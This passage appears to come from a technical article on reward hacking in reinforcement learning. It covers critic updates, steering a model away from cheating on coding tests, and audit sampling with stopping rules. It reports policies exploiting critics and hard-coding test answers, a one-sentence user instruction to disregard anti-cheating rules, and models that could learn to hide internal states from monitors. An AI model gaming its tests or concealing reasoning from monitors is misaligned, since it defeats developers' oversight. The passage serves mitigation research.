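Each time developers update the critic, the policy may find a new way to exploit it. If the hotel's developers teach the critic to reject pictures of calendars, the policy may turn to calendars that open but don't record the date, and after the next update to calendars that record the wrong date. The policies that Lyu and colleagues trained switched flaws in much the same way when one was blocked. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

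Retraining a reward model may not fix the flaw it targets. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studied models for clinical counselling and creative writing. Retraining the reward model on the bad habits found during training didn't prevent the hacking. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so that measure would not have revealed the failure. Separate penalties, which the system discovered and revised during training, allowed longer training and produced better responses, but this method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in the outputs.

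When a developer updates the critic, the policy checkpoint from which training resumes also matters. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained reward models over several rounds and found that overoptimization tended to decrease. But with some methods of initializing the policy for the next round, the policy often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Developers should therefore consider resuming from a checkpoint saved before the exploitation began.

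Updating the critic also makes scores on the training curve hard to compare before and after the update, because a 70 from the new critic may not mean the same as a 70 from the old one. Rescoring a fixed set of old pages after each update shows how the scale has shifted and, if the set includes earlier flaws, whether the critic still detects them.

### Changing the model's internal state

Another approach intervenes on the model while it works and leaves the reward unchanged. Meek, Cox and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (October 2026), using Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and programming tasks from ImpossibleBench. The tests in these tasks contradict the task description, so a model can pass them only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers.

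At each step of its reasoning, the model represents its state as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a direction among these states that separates cheating from honest work. In one method, they took the difference between the average state in sentences about cheating and the average state in sentences expressing a refusal to cheat. In another, they optimised a direction to make cheating sentences less likely and honest ones more likely. They then either added the direction to every state or applied a *cap*, which changes a state only if it points too far towards cheating.

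Each setting had 60 attempts, two for each of 30 tasks. The researchers also gave the model the original, solvable tasks to check that it could still program:

| Intervention | Cheated (%) | Submitted honest work (%) | Solved the original tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Written rules against cheating in the prompt | 2 | 78 | 77 |
| Cap on the difference direction | 0 | 75 | 72 |
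| Optimised direction added | 0 | 92 | 82 |

The fall in cheating is far too large to be chance, but the rise from 75% to 82% could be chance, and the last row is the best of 21 settings. The written rules did almost as well as the best direction, but they lost most of their effect when the user's message included one sentence telling the model to disregard any rule that kept it from passing the tests.

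The difference direction also reduced cheating on text questions unrelated to programming, from 42% to 28%. A newly optimised direction cut it to 6%, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%.

These experiments changed a finished model during use, not a policy in training, and involved no visual critic, so it is unclear how well the method would carry over. The researchers found their directions in sentences where the model discussed cheating, but a policy that writes nonworking date fields because they score well may never represent this as cheating. Training a policy while monitoring its internal states could also teach it to hide them. Meek and colleagues mention this danger as a reason not to train against such monitors.

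### How many pages people need to audit

People can look for flaws that no critic or test covers. If a flaw occurs in a share p of pages, a random sample of n pages contains at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 2%, this first exceeds 95% at n = 149, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is 0.049. Rarer flaws need proportionally larger samples:

| Share of pages with the flaw | Random pages needed |
|---|---|
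| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise the flaw whenever they see it. If they notice it only 70% of the time, they must review 213 pages instead of 149 to have the same chance of catching a flaw that occurs in 2% of pages. Even 149 pages take more than 12 hours at five minutes each. A clean sample shows only that any single flaw the auditors would recognise probably occurs in fewer than 2% of pages.

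Auditing the highest-scoring pages is also useful because training reinforces them. Suppose 64 of 3,200 pages (2%) contain a picture of a calendar. If the critic overrates such pages, half of them might be among the 320 with the highest scores, where they would make up 10%. A random sample of 29 of those 320 pages would then have a 95% chance of including at least one with a calendar.

Comparing the random pages with the top-scoring pages also shows whether the critic gives higher scores to pages with the flaw. If the flaw occurs in 2% of random pages and 10% of top-scoring pages, training is probably spreading it. If it is equally common in both, it may just be something the policy does badly. Since GRPO compares pages within a group, auditors should take the best page from each group rather than the highest-scoring pages overall, which may come mostly from easy requests.

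The random sample is still needed because high-scoring pages don't show how common a flaw is, and they leave out good pages that the critic wrongly rejects.

Part of this work can be automated. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent with no access to the training judge flagged all six hacked runs in one study. Such an agent is useful for choosing which pages people should review first, though it may miss the same problems the critic does.

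### A training plan with a stopping rule

Suppose a developer trains a policy to write hotel websites, with a visual critic that scores screenshots. Each step produces 256 pages, and the limit is 200 steps. The developer sets aside 300 requests that never appear in training and writes down the stopping rules before the run begins:

| Measurement | When | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from another model family, on 100 of the reserved requests | Every 20 steps | Its score is at least 5 points below its best at two checks in a row |
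| Browser tests of the main booking steps, on all 300 | Every 20 steps | The pass rate is at least 8 points below its best at two checks in a row |
| Human audit of 149 random pages and 149 best-in-group pages | Before training and at step 150 | A serious flaw has become clearly more common |

A sudden jump in reward or a collapse in its spread triggers an extra check, but doesn't stop the run by itself.

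The margins allow for noise. With 300 pages and a pass rate near 55%, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 4 points, so an 8-point fall is about two standard errors. Requiring the fall twice guards against a best score that was partly luck. If the outside judge costs 20 times as much per page as the critic, as in the medical experiment, its 100 pages add about 39% to the cost of scoring the 5,120 training pages between checks.

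The run might then go like this:

| Step | Training critic | Outside judge | Browser tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 48 | 40% |
| 20 | 56 | 53 | 47% |
| 40 | 62 | 57 | 54% |
| 60 | 67 | 60 | 57% |
| 80 | 71 | 62 | 52% |
| 100 | 75 | 63 | 48% |
| 120 | 78 | 64 | 46% |

The browser tests stop the run at step 120, when the pass rate is 11 points below its best. At step 100 it was 9 points below. The outside judge's scores would have let training continue, because the judge rates the same kind of screenshots as the critic and gives high scores to the same pages.

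The developer keeps the checkpoint from step 60 and has reviewers compare pages from steps 60 and 120. Among 149 random pages, they find a picture in place of a working calendar in 3 pages from step 60 and 12 from step 120. They also find it in 40 of the best-in-group pages from step 120. The developer adds a click on the date field to the reward and resumes training from step 60. Because the policy now trains on that check, the developer also needs new browser tests, which the reward doesn't use, to decide when to stop the next run.
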